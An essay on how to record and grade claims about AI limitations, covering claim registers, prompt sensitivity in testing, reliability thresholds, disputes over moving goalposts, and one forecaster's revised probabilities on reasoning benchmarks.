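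A forecast of progress that sets a deadline can be checked once the deadline passes, and many such forecasts have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026, and only one of the five had come true. It selects "the loudest public predictions", so this 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, someone who learned only about the failed predictions of progress would conclude that people overestimate AI, which is the opposite of what the failed limit claims suggest on their own.

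### A register of claims

A public register could remove much of this bias if it recorded every claim before anyone knew the result. The example entry below is for one of the puzzles in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*. Its pass mark and rules are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Language models can't reliably solve the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi by writing out the moves |
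| Date, and models tested | June 2025; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| How many attempts | 25 at each size, including the successes |
| What would refute it | 90 correct solutions in 100 attempts, with the discs renamed each time |
| Permitted help | Unlimited reasoning, but no code and no retries |
| Related claims | Other tasks with many dependent steps, counted as one group |
| Next test | Each time a leading developer releases a new model |
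| Status | Open |

The exact wording of a claim matters because people dispute it later. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus says the sceptics' position is that gains have become smaller since 2020–2022, and he denies that any of them ever said there were no gains. A new model that is somewhat better refutes the claim that there are no gains, but not the claim that gains have become smaller.

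It matters which models were tested, because a claim may already be out of date when it is published. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a forum post from February 2025, accuses Marcus of making such claims and points out that reasoning models did much better at the kind of task he discussed, since they can check their work. If the accusation is right, another model's later success at the task would not be evidence of progress since the claim.

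Academic papers seldom supply the information a register of refuted claims needs. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies of AI models that appeared in the year to July 2026. The newest model in the typical study was already 281 days old. In 35 of the studies, at least one of the tested model families had a newer public version. Only seven studies identified the exact version they had used, and only three clearly repeated their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. Iacono makes the sensible and easy proposal to write "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" instead of "large language models achieve 68%", and to retest the claims that a new model is most likely to overturn. Iacono includes statements that AI can or cannot do something among those claims.

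The closest thing to a register of claims about what language models cannot do covers only one critic, Gary Marcus. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, published in March 2026, davegoldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and found his specific, technical criticisms the most accurate. Including so many claims avoids the bias towards famous mistakes. But Claude and ChatGPT did the scoring, and in a discussion reproduced on the news aggregator frontpage, davegoldblatt acknowledged that no person had verified the verdicts. He had no good answer to the objection that using language models to judge claims about language models is circular.

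Readers in that discussion also thought the total mixed easy claims with hard ones. Marcus is right every time he says that models make mistakes, and a hundred such claims could outweigh one wrong forecast about where the technology is going. One reader proposed linking the claims in each argument, so that a true detail would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false conclusion. Linking claims would also help avoid counting three refutations as fifteen.

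Other projects have parts of the design. The State of AI Report makes about ten falsifiable predictions a year and has graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its forecasters grade their own predictions, and so does Marcus (2025). In *Review of past predictions*, he judged that six of his seven predictions about GPT-4 had largely held for the models of 2024 and that the other was still pending. He also attached levels of confidence to his predictions for 2025, which makes them more useful than most. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* grades a different sceptic's predictions, mostly about business. Luu found that the predictions that had come due were wrong, but could not grade most of the others because they were unfalsifiable or not yet due.

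An outside grader can still judge a prediction by a poor measure. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew. That growth is a fair test of his advice about training but a poor test of his claim about ability, because hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads some scans better.

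The choice of entries can bias even a private list. Willison (2024) quotes advice from Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can't do today but "can almost do", and to try them on each new model. Such a list is a good way to notice progress, but it would greatly exaggerate how often models overcome their limits, because it includes only tasks that they could already almost do.

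A better source of entries is a list that wasn't selected for claims that turned out to be false. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how Katja Grace asked machine learning researchers in 2016 when AI would reach each of a set of milestones, then repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. Only 17% of the researchers she approached in 2022 replied, which affects the quality of their forecasts but not the choice of milestones. For claims about what language models cannot do, someone could draw papers at random from a survey such as *LLLMs* (2025), which sorts research on the limitations of language models by topic, and retest the claims in those papers.

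### What one success shows

A register also needs a rule for weighing successes and failures, which shouldn't always count equally. Gwern stated the principle in a heading in *GPT 3* (2020): "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A model may fail because the prompt was unclear or gave too few examples. He compared this to testing the IQ of a child, who can easily score low from being bored or angry with the examiner but can hardly score high by accident.

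GPT-3's published score on Word in Context was no better than guessing, but better prompts raised it above 70%. For translation from French, OpenAI had put ten worked examples in the prompt, but a prompt with no examples, just "French:" followed by "English:", did better. Apparently GPT-3 treated the ten examples as a story to continue. Anyone who had concluded from the original scores that GPT-3 lacked these abilities would have been wrong even about the model they tested.

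Gwern concluded that the question is "whether any prompt works". A critic can't show that none does, because there is always another prompt to try. Successes also need some scrutiny. On a question with two possible answers, one right answer could easily be luck. When a person picks the best of many attempts, the result partly reflects that person's judgment. In his poetry experiments, Gwern read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems for each one he selected, but only about three to five GPT-3 poems. That ratio measures progress much better than the selected poems do, because it counts the failures.

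The asymmetry reverses when the claim is about reliability. Someone who needs a legal brief without invented cases isn't helped by learning that another prompt would have worked. One invented case refutes the claim that a model never invents cases, whereas one clean brief shows very little. To establish with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. Ordinary benchmarks can't establish this either. If a model scores 96.8% on a set of school problems, the other 3.2% could be the model's mistakes or errors in the answer key, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* gives examples of both.

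A prompt that improves some answers can make others worse, and a tester will notice this only by reporting every trial. Davis tried a prompt that let GPT-3 reply "Yo be real" to nonsense questions and "I don't know" to ones it couldn't answer, and he published all the examples he ran with it. GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" to three meaningful questions and "I don't know" to at least five that he considered quite easy.

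### Who moved the goalposts

By September 2026 some observers had lost patience with new tests. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, described a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, falsely claim that nobody ever denied it, and say they will reconsider when it does something else. He wrote this in the week that an OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem became news. He recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved such problems.

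Aaronson proposes a test in which you imagine sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years and ask whether your younger self would have taken it for the start of an AI singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI. If so, he says, you can't change the standard now ("No backsies"). He applies the test to himself first, and admits that he was wrong and Yudkowsky right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

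The charge of moving the goalposts is fair against anyone who named a test, saw AI pass it and then denied that it mattered. It is harder to justify against sceptics as a group. If one critic says in 2020 that models will never do arithmetic, and another says in 2026 that they can't organise a wedding, the goalposts seem to have moved even though neither critic changed their test. In Aaronson's sketch, the sceptic also chooses something that AI "is going to do next year". That assumes the next claim will be refuted, which is what the record is supposed to help us judge.

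Some sceptics reply that it was the other side that changed the standard. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people later weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do much of the economy's paid work. For them, as for Chollet, finding a new gap in a model's abilities is how one tests for generality.

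That is a good defence of new tests, provided the person who sets them also records what earlier tests showed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down early AI proofs partly because some of the problems had remained open through obscurity rather than depth. That argument doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. If a system proved it, they could still maintain that the system isn't generally intelligent, but they would need a different argument about the mathematics.

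People can also have an honest reason to change a standard after AI has met it. *Summits and Goalposts* compares AI to a contrast dye because it makes visible what is missing. People may think they want a friend who always listens, then discover from a chatbot that they also wanted something else. The designers of the Winograd schemas learned a similar lesson from their test, and publishing it as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* was the kind of concession Aaronson is asking for.

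### Doing a task and explaining the mind

Some of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. In the 2022 debate, the psychologist Pinker distinguished the engineering question of whether larger models are the way to build better AI from the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way these models do. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine can match or exceed a natural system and still be a bad theory of how that system works.

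He thought Marcus and Davis were mainly doing science. Scientists don't have to commit permanently to one decisive test, and they devise finer experiments as rival theories improve. The failures with juice and laundry were only part of his evidence. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children do pretty well after three years. Children also need people around them. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. A partly trained GPT also doesn't produce anything like baby talk.

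A later model's success with the old prompts doesn't refute any of this. GPT-4 could answer every question about dry cleaning and still have learned language in a way no child does. Pinker has done less well on the engineering question. He admitted at the time that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, but he doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He also noted that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them, but people now use language models for all three.

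The two questions are connected, because a system that reaches the right answer in a different way may fail in different cases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. It would be rash to predict from this what else the pigeons could do with the idea of a person. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. A tester who compared only the ratings would have missed the cases where the models were most likely to mislead someone.

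### One forecaster's revision

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* weighs the record of refuted claims against three specific weaknesses of mid-2024 models: solving disguised block-rearranging problems, planning trips and meetings, and solving Chollet's grid puzzles. Its writer then published probabilities and revised them four months later in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024).

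| Forecast | June 2024 | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at blocks and grids as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Models on their own reach 85% on the grids before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation reaches 85% with Python and repeated attempts | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% | 90%, marked as uncertain |
| The current architecture, with tools, does original AI research | 65% | 80% |

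The main reason for the change was o1-preview, which solved about half of the disguised block problems, whereas earlier models had solved almost none. It also scored 21.2% on a public set of the grid puzzles, against 9% for GPT-4o. The evidence about planning trips had collapsed because a reader found that the test was full of errors. One 14-day trip, for example, included stays of five, four and seven days.

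Each revision multiplied the odds by two or three, except for the forecast that went to 100%. This means the writer treated the new results as two or three times as likely if the forecast was going to come true as if it wasn't. That moderate response to a dramatic score seems about right for evidence from one model on a few tests. The 100% is more doubtful, because the forecast was about models improving "as they scale", and o1-preview improved largely through reasoning training and longer answers. The writer argued that this difference hardly mattered if the question was whether language models can reason at all.

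In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5% on hidden grid puzzles, though at enormous cost per puzzle. This arguably fulfilled the forecast that the writer had just raised to 20%, but one such surprise doesn't make 20% a bad estimate. The forecast about original AI research is still hard to judge because the writer never said what would count. The writer admitted this in a footnote to the first post, and was unwilling to bet for or against the forecast at a probability of 65%.
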